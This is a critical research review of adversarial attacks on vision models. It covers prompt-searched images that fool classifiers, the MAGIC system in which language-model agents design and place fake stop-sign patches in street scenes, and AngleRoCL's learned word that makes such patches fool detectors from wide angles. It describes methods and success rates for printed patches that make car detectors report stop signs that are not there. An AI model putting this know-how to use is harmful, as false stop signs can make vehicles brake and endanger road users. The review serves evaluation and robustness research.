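The classifiers mislabel about a third of the images when the prompt's words are chosen at random, and the search more than doubles that rate. Even without a search, an animal in odd clothes and odd weather is hard for them to classify.

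How much random words hurt also depends on the classifier. They led ImageNet classifiers to mislabel 3% of chickens and 76.5% of dogs, while the adapted classifiers mislabelled 46.8% of chickens and 12.7% of dogs. (ImageNet classifiers got 29.2% of dogs wrong even with a plain prompt.)

Zhu and colleagues then counted words in the prompts behind 198 misclassified images. "Green" filled the colour slot in 61.0% of them, "stretching" the posture slot in 53.3% and "two" the number slot in 50.5%. "Foggy" and "humid" were the most common weather words, and many of the animals wore clothes or glasses. These counts alone don't show that each word helps cause misclassification, because in a genetic algorithm a word with no effect can spread by sharing a prompt with an effective one.

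The researchers also ran a more informative, direct test, putting the frequent words into 12 new prompts and generating 48 images from them with Midjourney. ResNet101, a widely used classifier, mislabelled 35 of the images (72.9%). The researchers compare this with 29.3% for random words, which is exactly the average in the table. They may therefore have reused the earlier result instead of generating a matching control set, though the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

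### Whether the animal is still there

A search that rewards wrong labels will also reward pictures that don't contain the animal. Metzen and colleagues warn about these false errors, where the generator fails to draw what the prompt named and the classifier is correct not to give the image that label. The CLIP part of the score is meant to prevent this. Ten volunteers rated how clearly the images showed the intended animal on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.1 for searches with the CLIP part and 3.3 for searches without it. So most images found with CLIP probably do show the animal, while most found without it don't.

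Still, CLIP is a loose check that an image shows the right animal, because an image can match the right description well and a wrong one better. Jia and colleagues used the search with Z-Image, an open generator, to build a test set of 1,000 animal pictures. The search had favoured images that CLIP matched to the right animal, but when CLIP models had to choose a label for each picture, they were correct only 38.25% of the time. SigLIP2, a newer model of the same general type, labelled more of the pictures correctly, which suggests that many of them were recognisable.

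Metzen and colleagues made a similar comparison between models. One classifier misclassified 25% of their images of orange minivans in snow as snowplows, and another only 1%. The second classifier got nearly all of the images right, so most must have shown minivans. This kind of comparison can't confirm what Zhu and colleagues' images show, because nearly every classifier tried misclassified them.

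### Transfer of the prompt and transfer of the image

The researchers tested whether a prompt found with one generator also works with others. They took 50 prompts found with Midjourney and 50 found with Stable Diffusion, gave each set to seven generators, and made 200 images per generator. The table shows the share of images that ResNet101 mislabelled.

| Generator drawing the images | Prompts found with Midjourney | Prompts found with Stable Diffusion |
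|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 93% | 57% |
| Stable Diffusion | 73% | 73% |
| DALL-E 2 | 78% | 58% |
| DALL-E 3 | 63% | 53% |
| Mysterious XL | 80% | 60% |
| Dreamshaper XL | 90% | 80% |
| Real Cartoon XL | 80% | 80% |

Excluding the generator used in the search, the rates average 77% for prompts found with Midjourney and 65% for those found with Stable Diffusion. These rates look high partly because there is no baseline for each generator. If random words produce errors in a third of images, only the errors above that rate are due to the search. A generator that draws cartoons may also cause errors whatever the prompt, since the classifier learned mainly from photographs. But the lowest rate for any pair of generators, 53%, is well above the random-word rates in the earlier table, so one generator's quirks alone are unlikely to explain the effect.

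Image transfer means that an image made to fool one classifier also fools another. Zhu and colleagues made 100 images to fool ResNet and gave them to 11 other classifiers, which mislabelled 86% to 92% of them. Images made to fool an adversarially trained ConvNeXt misled the other classifiers 72% to 88% of the time.

Prompt transfer is evidence about the cause of the misclassification, because each generator draws new pixels and whatever carries over must come largely from what the words describe. Image transfer could also work through non-robust features that classifiers share. But image transfer is what matters to someone with a printed picture, because the picture can no longer change and the camera's software may be unknown.

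### The photographed prints

Zhu and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the prints and classified the photographs with ResNet101. They write that the results "indicated the success of our physical attacks". The article omits the number of prints, the camera distance, angle and lighting, and the success rate, leaving these details to a supplement. It also doesn't mention printing ordinary images for comparison.

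The missing comparison is a serious problem, because any wrong label counts as a success. If the print is blurry or the photograph dark, the classifier makes more mistakes and the attack seems stronger. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, measured how large this effect can be. They printed 20 ordinary photographs and rephotographed them under five levels of light with automatic exposure. Twelve classifier set-ups labelled 53.9% correctly on average when the pictures were small on the page, and 87.6% when the pictures were larger and the camera zoomed in. Another team had printed the same 20 pictures on plastic banners and photographed them. On those photographs accuracy was only 28.4%, so ordinary images would have counted as successful attacks more than 70% of the time.

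Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) had used a better design eight years earlier. Each printed page held pairs of clean and adversarial pictures, with codes in the margin so that software could crop every photograph the same way. One version of the test used 102 pairs in which the classifier had labelled the clean file correctly and the adversarial file wrongly. They then measured accuracy on both kinds of print, along with the "destruction rate", the share of adversarial images that no longer fooled the classifier once photographed. The clean prints show how many errors come from the camera alone.

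### Meaning against pixel noise

Zhu and colleagues suggest that their images "may be more robust in the physical world" because they mislead through things that words can describe, whereas attacks made of pixel noise or image edits tend to weaken when printers shift colours. This is plausible up to a point, because fog, a posture or a coat covers far more than one camera pixel. Other images generated from the same prompt also usually mislead the classifier, even though their pixels are completely different.

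Their best evidence comes from ordinary photographs of real animals rather than from the prints. ResNet101 mislabelled 42% of 50 photographs found by searching Google for scenes containing the frequent words, compared with 14% of 50 found with random words. Metzen and colleagues had a similar result on a smaller scale. They found 16 real photographs resembling their snowy minivan scene, and classifiers mistook between 6 and 8 of them for snowplows. But they picked those photographs partly by hand and report no matching set of ordinary minivans. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (2024) reports that misleading three-dimensional changes to objects also work when reproduced physically, and against varied backgrounds.

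But the error rate fell from 72.9% on generated images to 42% on photographs. One possible reason is that a search such as "a cat is stretching" matches only one of the troublesome features, while the prompts combined several. Another is that the generated images contain fine patterns that mislead the classifier and that a printer could destroy. Zhu and colleagues' experiments don't separate these explanations. Doing so would require printing generated images, clean images and pixel-noise images, photographing them all in the same way, and calculating a destruction rate for each kind of attack.

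Later work on images generated from text has not made that comparison. Jia and colleagues tested only image files. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, keep the prompt fixed and adjust the image while the diffusion model is generating it. Their optimiser also added fog, in this case to a picture of a castle. They also made three-dimensional objects, optimised over many simulated camera positions, and rendered them again with different lighting, material and camera settings. A classifier's accuracy on the objects rose from 7.7% to 20.0%, so the attack weakened but still mostly worked. Without the method's main step, accuracy after the same changes was 59.1%. They ran all these tests in software, and they list real-world use among the things still to be improved. Their result is also little evidence about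 prompts alone, since an optimiser had shaped the objects.

### What an attacker could do with a misread scene

Even if every print still fooled the classifier, it isn't clear whom that would endanger. Zhu and colleagues' classifier gives one label to a whole picture, and the adversarial content includes the weather and the background. A picture hung in a street is only a small part of a much larger scene. A detector would first have to find the animal inside the poster, and the researchers did not test a detector. It also doesn't matter if a car fails to recognise a dog on a poster, because there is no dog to avoid. A false stop sign does matter, because a car may brake for it.

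The attacker also doesn't choose which wrong label the classifier assigns. This limit comes only from the scoring rule, because Metzen and colleagues could instead rank their prompts by the score of a particular wrong class, such as "snowplow". A search over words could therefore target a class that affects how a car drives, but the resulting image would still have to work as an object within a scene.

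The attack makes more sense where the classifier receives the complete file. Zhu and colleagues mention social networks that automatically screen uploaded images, but that process doesn't involve a printer or camera.

Instead of printing a picture, an attacker could alter the real scene, for example by repainting a van or dressing an animal, but could not control whether there is fog. Fog and orange vans also occur without an attacker, and the real photographs show that classifiers already fail on such scenes. The search is therefore more useful for finding a classifier's weak spots before it goes into use, which was the purpose of Metzen and colleagues, than for planning a physical attack.

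## Generated patches placed in street scenes

Yun Xing and colleagues pasted the stop-sign pictures of Sato and colleagues into street photographs to test how well they work as part of a larger scene. They then built *MAGIC*, a system in which language models design a patch for a particular scene and choose where to put it. The paper, also called *MAGIC*, first appeared in December 2024, and a revised version with the same main results came out in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026.

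### The stop signs get a background

Pasting a picture into a scene both shrinks it and surrounds it with other objects. To separate the two effects, the researchers pasted each picture into a street photograph and, at the same size and position, into a plain black image. YOLOv5 reported a stop sign for 37% of the pictures on black. In three street scenes the rate was 17%, 13% and 12%, so the background alone eliminated more than half of the detections. Black makes detection easier, though, because there are no other objects around the picture and its edges stand out sharply.

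The same picture could work in one street scene but not in another. The researchers tried three pictures in each of three scenes, and YOLOv5's confidence reached 0.5 in four of the nine combinations. YOLOv5 detected one picture with a confidence of 0.80 in one scene but didn't detect it in another.

For each of the four successful combinations, the researchers then moved the picture around a three-by-three grid and tried four sizes. Large pictures gave similar results in every position, while small ones worked in some positions and failed in others. The researchers didn't retest the combinations that had failed, so they did not show whether a better position could have made those work.

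Detectors also miss real objects when the surroundings change. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) altered the size, position or background of objects in ordinary photographs and tested five detectors on the results. On average, a standard accuracy score kept 94% of its value when objects moved and 81% when they shrank, and shrinking roughly doubled the number of missed objects. New natural backgrounds raised the number of misses by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. The detectors seemed to propose fewer boxes rather than give the right boxes lower scores.

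So some of the drop from 37% probably has nothing to do with adversarial images. Pasting a real stop sign into the same three scenes would have shown how much, but Xing and colleagues report no such test. Pasting itself may also affect the results. *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) points out that it leaves abrupt edges, and that moving a pasted object can change a detector's output elsewhere in the picture.

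### Three agents in a loop

MAGIC is meant to fit the patch to the scene. It consists of three agents, all of them the language model GPT-4o with different instructions:

1. The generation agent writes a prompt for a picture that a detector should take for a stop sign and a person for abstract art. Stable Diffusion 2 draws the picture.
2. The placement agent receives a photograph of the scene in which software has outlined and numbered the main elements. It picks a position and a size, and the program pastes the patch there.
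3. The examination agent receives the detector's result for the combined image. A separate language model, standing in for a human observer, rates how natural the patch looks in the scene.

The loop ends when both scores are high enough:

$$D(I_i) \ge \theta \quad \text{and} \quad E(I_i) \ge \delta$$

Here $I_i$ is the combined image in round $i$, $D$ is the detector's confidence that the patch is a stop sign, $E$ is the naturalness score from 0 to 1, and $\theta$ and $\delta$ are the two thresholds. If either score is below its threshold, the examination agent suggests changes and another round begins. Like the genetic algorithm of Zhu and colleagues, the loop uses only the detector's output, so an attacker doesn't need the detector's weights.

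Neither of the two checks tests whether a person would take the patch for a stop sign, and the naturalness score covers the patch's position and size. The only safeguard is the generation agent's instructions. Patches that keep more of the recognition cues are easier to detect. When the researchers pasted Sato and colleagues' pictures at random positions in the first scene, the average success rate was 44% with altered text, 19% with an altered shape and 8% with all four cues altered. A loop that rewards high detector scores will therefore tend to favour pictures that also look like stop signs to people. The researchers didn't survey people, and they don't report which cues their successful patches lacked.

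### Results in six scenes

For the main test, the researchers took six photographs from nuImages, a set of pictures from car-mounted cameras, and made 50 patches for each. The table shows the share of patches that a detector reported as a stop sign with at least 0.5 confidence, averaged over YOLOv5, RT-DETR and YOLOv10. For comparison, it includes Sato and colleagues' pictures with altered text, one of the two most effective kinds.

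| Scene | Altered-text pictures, random position | Altered-text pictures, placement agent | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 81% |
| 2 | 50% | 53% | 84% |
| 3 | 42% | 45% | 89% |
| 4 | 40% | 44% | 83% |
| 5 | 50% | 53% | 79% |
| 6 | 42% | 47% | 91% |

At a threshold of 0.8, which the researchers report only for the first scene, MAGIC's average falls to 58.66%, still about twice the 29% for altered-text pictures at random positions. The placement agent did not help those pictures at the higher threshold, and their rate with it was 26%.

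The published version adds a comparison with patches from two older attacks that optimise pixels, which succeeded between 3% and 17% of the time. The comparison is hard to interpret because one attack comes from work on hiding attacks, and *MAGIC* doesn't explain how the researchers adapted it to make a sign appear.

### How much of this is selection?

The researchers also ran the system with parts removed, in two of the scenes:

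| Version | Scene 1 | Scene 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation agent alone | 3.33% | 1.33% |
| With the placement agent | 5.33% | 5.00% |
| With detector feedback | 45.00% | 50.00% |
| Full system | 80.66% | 84.00% |

Without feedback, GPT-4o's prompts did far worse than the ones Sato and colleagues wrote by hand. With detector feedback, they did about as well as the hand-written altered-text prompts. The rise to over 80% with the full system is harder to explain. That system adds the naturalness check, which can only reject patches, and the placement agent, which had achieved little by itself. Perhaps placement helps once the agent receives the detector's score, because it can then move or enlarge a patch that has failed. Large patches work more reliably, so an agent would raise the success rate just by choosing bigger ones. The researchers don't report how large the patches were.

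Repeated tries could also account for much of the gain. The loop keeps a patch if it fools the detector and otherwise tries again, whereas each of Sato and colleagues' pictures got one try. If a single try works with probability $p$, at least one of three independent tries works with probability $1-(1-p)^3$. In the first scene, altered-text pictures at random positions fooled YOLOv5 46% of the time, RT-DETR 56% and YOLOv10 30%. Pasting in three such pictures and keeping one that worked would raise these rates to 84%, 91% and 66%. The average, 80%, is almost equal to MAGIC's rate, and this method needs no language model.

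That calculation lets the attacker choose separately for each detector, which MAGIC may not have done. The researchers call the detector in the loop the "target object detector" but don't name it. The first version of the paper mentions 50 patches in total per scene, which suggests that all three detectors judged the same patches. If they did, and only one of them was in the loop, the rates for the other two measure transfer, and selection would explain less of those rates. RT-DETR has the highest rate in five of the six scenes, which might mean it was the detector in the loop, but it was also usually the easiest to fool with Sato and colleagues' pictures.

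The rates show that selection was incomplete. According to the first version, refinement continues until a patch passes both checks, and the supplement's instructions to the agents set the confidence threshold at 0.8. Every patch should therefore score at least 0.8 on the detector in the loop. In the first scene, 56% of patches did so on YOLOv5, 74% on RT-DETR and 46% on YOLOv10. Either the loop used some other detector or it stopped refining some patches after a certain number of rounds. Neither version reports a limit on rounds or the average number used, so the older pictures can't be given the same number of tries for comparison.

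An attacker can test patches on a photograph before printing them, so selecting the ones that work is a legitimate advantage. But some patches pass only by luck in that photograph, and these are likely to do worse in a new one.

### Agents or a simpler search

If most of the gain comes from trying again, a search that needs less computation might do as well as three language-model agents. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes a search for patches that hide objects, which chooses each patch's position and size from the detector's scores alone. The patches suppressed detection in 77.5% of cases and typically covered 8.3% of the image. That success rate can't be compared with Xing and colleagues' rate, because hiding an object is a different task from making one appear. Xing and colleagues didn't test their agents against this kind of search.

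Choosing a patch's position without feedback has brought modest gains elsewhere too. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) used software that outlines objects to place a patch where it would cover as much of an object as possible. With a patch covering 5% of the picture, the classifier ResNet-50 gave a wrong label 46% of the time, compared with 39% for random positions. Such a patch works partly by covering the object, which a false stop sign doesn't need to do.

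A language model can flag a poster in the sky as out of place, which a search over detector scores cannot do. Several positions in the researchers' own re-test were implausible in this way. Across the six scenes, the average naturalness score was 0.20–0.40 for pictures at random positions, 0.50–0.77 when the placement agent positioned the same pictures, and 0.89–0.99 for the full system. The full system's scores are partly circular, because its loop uses the same score as a stopping criterion. The improvement from the placement agent alone is better evidence, although the judge was still a language model rather than a person.

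### Printed patches at the roadside

For the physical tests, the researchers photographed a scene, ran the system on the photograph, printed the patch and put it up in the suggested place. They then took a new photograph with the patch at the planned size. This photograph showed nearly the same view that the system had designed the patch for, so a patch that worked in these tests might not work from further away.

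The street tests took place at two sites, a busy bus stop with two patches and a quieter road beside a college with one. YOLOv10, which had been the hardest of the three detectors to fool with the older pictures, reported a stop sign for all three patches. Confidence was generally lower than in the digital tests. The paper presents these as individual cases and does not give a success rate, the number of photographs taken or the number of failures. A supplement adds more sites, including a car park, and one place where three different patches all fooled the three detectors. These cases show that printed patches of this kind can work, but not how often they do.

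In the supplement, the researchers also turned a patch by 15, 30 and 45 degrees and showed it at widths of 128, 160 and 192 pixels to imitate different distances. They report that confidence fell but stayed above 0.5. The widths represent only a 1.5-fold change in distance, compared with a sixfold change for a car that approaches from 30 m to 5 m. Even the smallest patch is as wide as a 60 cm poster seen from about 9 m away with the camera assumed in the earlier table. In the researchers' own grid test, patches were least sensitive to position in this range.

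MAGIC also says that its patches withstand the colour shift of printing, but it didn't measure the effect of colour separately. Its evidence is a set of before-and-after pictures in which detection confidence drops sharply for Sato and colleagues' images once they are printed, but holds for MAGIC's. MAGIC's patches had been designed for those scenes, which gave them an advantage unrelated to colour. *AngleRoCL* (Ji, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which shares two researchers with MAGIC, later tested printed patches made with MAGIC's generation step alone. Over a wide range of angles, these patches succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 28% for pictures made by Sato and colleagues' method.

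Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test bad weather, darkness or noisy cameras. They also didn't test a moving car. A patch designed around one view might work on a car that keeps detected signs in memory, like some of those tested by Wang and colleagues, but not on one that needs several consecutive detections.

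## Viewing angle and a learned word for angle robustness

Xing and colleagues turned their patch by at most 45 degrees, but a car's camera can view a poster from further to the side. Suppose a poster stands 4 m to one side of a car's path and faces the oncoming traffic. The camera views it 8 degrees off head-on from 30 m away, and 39 degrees off from 5 m away. If the poster hangs on a wall parallel to the road, those angles become 82 and 51 degrees. Ji and colleagues tested stop-sign patches at angles from edge-on on one side to edge-on on the other, then taught a text-to-image model a new word meant to make its patches work at more of those angles. They presented the method, AngleRoCL (angle-robust concept learning), at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

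### Confidence from the front and from the side

Ji and colleagues used 15 types of prompt like those of Sato and colleagues, each altering a different combination of recognition cues, and generated 50 patches with each type. They used software to paste each patch into a street photograph as it would look from 180 angles, one degree apart, which produced 135,000 images in total. At each angle, they averaged a detector's stop-sign confidence over the 50 patches of each type.

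With most types of prompt, confidence was highest near the head-on view and fell towards both sides. Altering more cues generally lowered confidence, but prompts that altered the same number of cues gave very different results, and only a few types worked well. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat all this with prints, but report that a smaller printed test with fewer angles led to similar conclusions.

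Part of the loss is geometric, because a patch looks narrower from the side. A patch that is 150 pixels wide from the front is 39 pixels wide at 75 degrees and 13 at 85 degrees, so almost nothing is left to detect at the widest angles.

Other physical tests show that attacks don't always work best when viewed head-on. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, studied patches that hide people from a detector. They showed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures and filmed from up to 45 degrees to either side. They expected the patches to work best head-on and steadily less well toward each side, but this was only roughly true, and some patches still worked at the most extreme angles.

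Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, found that the effect of angle depends on distance. They stuck printed patches on seven objects, including a stop sign and a book, to make a classifier report a label of their choice. At less than 1 m, the patches worked in 63% of photographs taken within 15 degrees of head-on and in 0.2% of those taken from 45 degrees or more. At 1 to 3 m, the rates were 61% and 67%, so the sharp drop seen at close range did not occur. The seven objects may not be equally represented in each group, so the slightly higher rate from the side could be an accident.

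### The angle-aware success rate

To compare patches, Ji and colleagues combine the results from all angles into one number, the angle-aware success rate:

$$\int_{\Omega} w(\theta)\,\text{ASR}(\theta)\,d\theta \times 100\%, \qquad \int_{\Omega} w(\theta)\,d\theta = 1$$

Here $\theta$ is the viewing angle and $\Omega$ is the range of angles tested. $\text{ASR}(\theta)$ is the attack success rate at angle $\theta$, the share of patches that the detector reports as a stop sign. The weight $w(\theta)$ sets how much each angle counts. A tester interested in posters that face traffic could give most of the weight to small angles.

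The paper doesn't state the weights, but the printed results are consistent with equal weights. In that test, each detector judged 25 patches from 15 angles, or 375 photographs per method. If every photograph counted the same, each rate would correspond to a whole number of photographs out of 375, and 19 of the 20 rates do.

If all angles across the full 180 degrees count equally, a patch that always works within 30 degrees of head-on and never beyond scores 33%, the same as a patch that works a third of the time at every angle. The score also depends on the range of angles, so scores from tests with different ranges are not directly comparable.

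### Asking for robustness in words

The simplest way to get a patch that works from the side would be to request one in the prompt. Ji and colleagues tried adding a phrase such as "detectable at multiple angles" before the description of the sign, in the middle and at the end. The table gives the angle-aware success rate averaged over five detectors.

| Cue altered | No request | Request at the start | In the middle | At the end |
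|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 34% | 49% | 50% |
| Shape | 31% | 11% | 27% | 27% |
| Colour | 45% | 23% | 36% | 38% |
| Text | 50% | 31% | 48% | 43% |
| Pattern | 38% | 16% | 41% | 32% |
| All four | 28% | 16% | 25% | 29% |

The request lowered the rate in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Ji and colleagues conclude that the generators' text encoders can't interpret such an abstract goal. That is probably right, since captions in training data seldom describe how a detector will respond to a picture, but it doesn't explain why the request lowered the rate. A long extra phrase may simply reduce the influence of the words "stop sign" on the picture. The request lowered the rate by far the most when it came at the start of the prompt, where it delays the object's name the longest. The researchers didn't test an equally long but irrelevant phrase, which would have shown whether length was the problem.

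The first row also provides a useful baseline, since even patches made from a prompt for an ordinary stop sign scored only 60% over the full range of angles.

### Textual inversion with a detector as the teacher

Since ordinary words didn't help, Ji and colleagues made a new one using textual inversion. A text encoder first looks up each word of a prompt in a table that stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every word or word fragment it knows. Textual inversion adds an entry to this table and adjusts the new embedding until prompts containing the new word reproduce what a set of pictures shows. Everything else in the generator stays frozen. People normally use the technique to teach a generator a particular object or style from their own pictures.

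AngleRoCL replaces the example pictures with feedback from a detector. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program inserts the new word into one of 39 stop-sign prompts, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws a picture.
2. Software distorts the picture to show how it would look from one of nine angles, which range from 75 degrees on one side to 75 degrees on the other. This distortion of a flat image is called a projective transformation.
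3. The detector YOLOv5 returns its confidence that the distorted picture contains a stop sign.
4. If the confidence is below a target, the program calculates which change to the embedding would raise it and makes that change.

In symbols, the program looks for the embedding

$$F^{*} = \arg\min_{F}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\max\big(y - \text{Det}(\text{Proj}(I_F,\theta)),\,0\big)\Big]$$

where $I_F$ is a picture generated with the embedding $F$, $\text{Proj}$ the distortion for angle $\theta$, $\text{Det}$ the detector's confidence and $y$ the target. Once the confidence at some angle reaches $y$, that angle contributes nothing more, so training concentrates on the angles where the picture still fails.

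This is a form of expectation over transformation, but it adjusts one word rather than the pixels of one image, and that word can then be used in many prompts. Yuan and Zhang's tests of optimised patches in three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes provide some support for simulating geometry in particular. Patches optimised over changes of position, size and perspective worked across a fairly wide range of views, while those optimised only over blur, noise and compression hardly worked.

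Making the word requires the weights of both the generator and a detector. After that, anyone with the right generator can add it to a stop-sign prompt without a detector or further optimisation. The embedding works only with the text encoder it was learned with, so an attacker can't type the word into a commercial service such as Midjourney, where the prompt search of Zhu and colleagues works. Ji and colleagues tried only Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is now old. The method needs only modest computing power, since all the experiments in the paper took about six weeks on two Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards.

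### Results on screen

The main digital test used six street photographs, one from each of the six camera positions on a car. The researchers took 100 patches made with Sato and colleagues' prompts for altered text or pattern, and another 100 per scene made with prompts from MAGIC's generation agent alone. They generated every patch again with the same random noise and the learned word in the prompt, so the word was the only difference within a pair. Each patch was in the centre of the photograph and covered about 1.5% of it when seen from the front.

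Across all scenes, all angles and five detectors, the learned word raised the angle-aware success rate from 23.79% to 36.02% for the plain prompts and from 26.26% to 32.51% for MAGIC's prompts. If the patches worked up to some angle and failed beyond it, the increase for the plain prompts would mean that this limit moved from about 21 to about 32 degrees on either side.

Adding the word raised the rate in 58 of 60 comparisons, each covering one scene, detector and type of prompt. Even without YOLOv5, the detector used in training, the rate rose from 24% to 35% for the plain prompts and from 26% to 32% for MAGIC's. The scene also had a large effect. With the word added, the plain prompts scored 24% in one photograph and 48% in another.

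### Results in print

For the printed test, Ji and colleagues chose 25 matched pairs for each type of prompt, printed them on ordinary A4 paper and put them up beside a road near a college. They moved the camera around each print at a constant distance and photographed it every 10 degrees, from 70 degrees on one side to 70 degrees on the other. The table gives the angle-aware success rates.

| Detector | Plain prompts | With learned word | MAGIC's prompts | With learned word |
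|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (used in training) | 15.20% | 60.80% | 17.33% | 72.53% |
| YOLOv3 | 7.73% | 16.00% | 4.27% | 27.73% |
| YOLOv10 | 22.40% | 42.20% | 9.60% | 55.73% |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.27% | 69.87% | 39.73% | 83.73% |
| RT-DETR | 56.27% | 69.87% | 42.67% | 89.60% |
| Average | 28.37% | 51.75% | 22.72% | 65.86% |

The rate rose for both types of prompt and every detector, including the four not used in training. It roughly doubled or more in seven of the ten comparisons. Bagley and colleagues had less success with transfer. They tested their hiding patches physically against other detectors and judged the results not good enough to report.

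With the learned word, MAGIC's patches often fooled at least one detector, RT-DETR, even at 50 to 70 degrees from head-on. RT-DETR found a stop sign in 336 of the 375 photographs of these patches. Only 225 were taken within 40 degrees of head-on, so it must have found one in at least 111 (74%) of the 150 taken at wider angles. For this detector, a higher average over angles therefore can't be due only to patches working better from the front.

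The gain doesn't depend on one background, since it also appeared at two more sites in a smaller test with ten patches per method. The word raised the average for the plain prompts from 19% to 38% at one site and from 28% to 47% at the other. For MAGIC's prompts, the average rose from 15% to 55% and from 25% to 69%.

The size of the learned word's effect is harder to trust. Patches usually lose strength in print, but those with the learned word scored much higher on paper than on screen. The print tests left out angles beyond 70 degrees, which explains some of the difference. But even if every digital patch failed at those angles, excluding them would raise MAGIC's digital score only from 32.51% to about 42%, far below its 65.86% in print. The learned word also helped the plain prompts more than MAGIC's prompts on screen, but helped MAGIC's more in print.

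One possible reason is how the researchers picked the 25 pairs. They call the pairs "carefully selected" and representative but don't give the criterion. If they favored pairs in which the version with the word looked strong, the gain measured on the prints would be larger than typical. The background and the apparent size of the patch also differed slightly from those in the digital test.

The paper is inconsistent about where the prints hung. One passage says the researchers attached them to stop signs, and another mentions only a fixed location. If a real stop sign was visible behind the prints, the result would be meaningless. That seems unlikely, because an older type of adversarial patch, tested in the same way, scored 0% with all five detectors, and they would probably have reported a visible stop sign in those photographs too.

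That 0% is limited evidence about older attacks in general, because the researchers used only the best patch they had made with the older method, which was originally designed for classifiers. In the digital test it averaged 5.54% and varied widely between scenes and detectors.

### Adjusting pixels instead of a word

A better comparison with pixel optimisation comes from an ablation, a test that replaces one part of a method to see how much it matters. Ji and colleagues kept the detector's feedback but used it to change the pixels of a patch directly. These patches did very well from the angles used in training and against YOLOv5. They did poorly from other angles and against other detectors, while patches made with the learned word worked about equally well throughout. The team reports the results only as a graph, and describes the failure as severe overfitting in a caption on the project's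 website.

Overfitting is expected because a picture has hundreds of thousands of pixel values to adjust, enough to build a separate pattern for each of nine views and one detector. An embedding has far fewer numbers, and they affect the image only through a generator that draws recognisable things. The learned word can't easily specify a fine pattern that fits one view of one detector, because it has to work with many prompts and with new random noise each time.

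The comparison may overstate the word's advantage, because nine fixed angles are a poor training set for pixels. Athalye and colleagues drew new random transformations at every step, which makes it harder to overfit to a few views. The ablation shows that a word generalises better than pixels from this limited training, but a pixel attack with denser sampling might do much better.

### Does the word just make the patch look more like a stop sign?

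Like MAGIC's loop, the training rewards high detector scores, and drawing a more ordinary stop sign is a very reliable way to get them. A patch that people also recognise as a stop sign may still confuse a car, but it no longer shows the difference between what people and detectors recognise that made these images interesting.

To learn what the word had come to mean, Ji and colleagues compared its embedding with those of known words using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. Colour words came closest, with "red" at 0.113, "green" at 0.097 and "blue" at 0.095. "Circle" scored 0.048, while "square" and "triangle" were negative. The researchers infer that colour matters most for robustness to angle. This makes sense, because a sign seen from the side looks narrower, which distorts its outline and lettering but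 not its colour.

All these similarities are weak, and green and blue are nearly as close to the learned word as red is, so the list alone doesn't show that the word makes signs redder. The results on prompts that alter the sign's colour are more informative. The first column shows the angle-aware success rate with no cue altered, and the others show the rate with the colour altered.

| Detector | No cue altered | Colour altered | Colour altered, learned word |
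|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 60% | 62% | 64% |
| RT-DETR | 75% | 72% | 72% |
| YOLOv3 | 58% | 49% | 67% |
| YOLOv10 | 53% | 21% | 60% |
| YOLOv5 | 57% | 21% | 62% |

Changing the colour hardly affected the results for Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, and adding the word did almost nothing. For YOLOv5 and YOLOv10, the results fell by more than 30 percentage points when the colour changed and rose by slightly more than that when the word was added. This pattern would appear if the word put red back into signs for which the prompt specified blue or yellow. Ji and colleagues instead take the numbers as proof that the word compensates for the missing colour. The results don't rule this out. The two detectors that gained most also had the most room to improve, and all three with clear gains belong to the YOLO family, as does the one used in training.

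The word must do more than restore colour. It also raised the average from 60% to 76% when the prompt asked for an ordinary stop sign, with no cue altered and so no missing red to restore. The word may have made the sign larger, plainer or closer to the standard design, all of which would help people recognise it too.

Three of the eight example prompts in MAGIC describe a red octagon with white lettering or symbols, and one of those three simply describes a normal stop sign, including the word STOP. A detector that reports a stop sign in such a picture is classifying it much as a person would. If many of the 25 printed pairs came from prompts like this, the 65.86% would be weak evidence about adversarial images. The researchers don't list which prompts they used for the prints.

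Ji and colleagues wanted patches that look unsuspicious to people and that a detector takes for a stop sign, but they measured only the second. The survey by Sato and colleagues doesn't show whether these patches still pass unnoticed, because it used images from other generators and none with the learned word. Only a study with people could settle that, and showing participants both versions of each pair would be enough. An easier check would be to replace the learned word with the ordinary word "red" and see how much of the gain remains.

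### Height, distance and flat distortion

Ji and colleagues moved the camera only sideways, in both training and tests. Leaving out vertical movement matters little for a camera on a car, because a poster 1.2 m higher than the camera is only about 13 degrees above it from 5 m away and 2 degrees from 30 m. Vertical angle matters more for cameras on poles, which view nearby objects from steeply above. Bagley and colleagues did vary the vertical angle, by 20 degrees up and down, but with hiding patches.

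Distance is a more serious limit, because training and the main tests each used only one distance. In the printed test, the patch filled 1.5% to 2% of the photograph. A sheet of A4 fills that much only when an ordinary camera is within a few metres.

The researchers tested two apparent sizes in the digital setting, though only for patches made without the learned word. The larger filled about 30% of the picture and the smaller about 5%. From the larger size to the smaller, the angle-aware success rate fell from 92% to 87% with no cue altered, from 68% to 53% with the colour altered, and from 52% to 20% with the shape altered. With the pattern altered, it rose slightly, from 69% to 73%, perhaps because a pattern blurs into the background colour when the patch is small. Even the smaller patches covered three times the area of those in the main test. With the camera assumed in the earlier table,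 a 60 cm poster would look that large from about 4.5 m.

So the learned word may work well only within a narrow range of distances, as Ji and colleagues suspect. They expect a word trained on smaller patches to depend more on shape, and they propose training at several distances at once.

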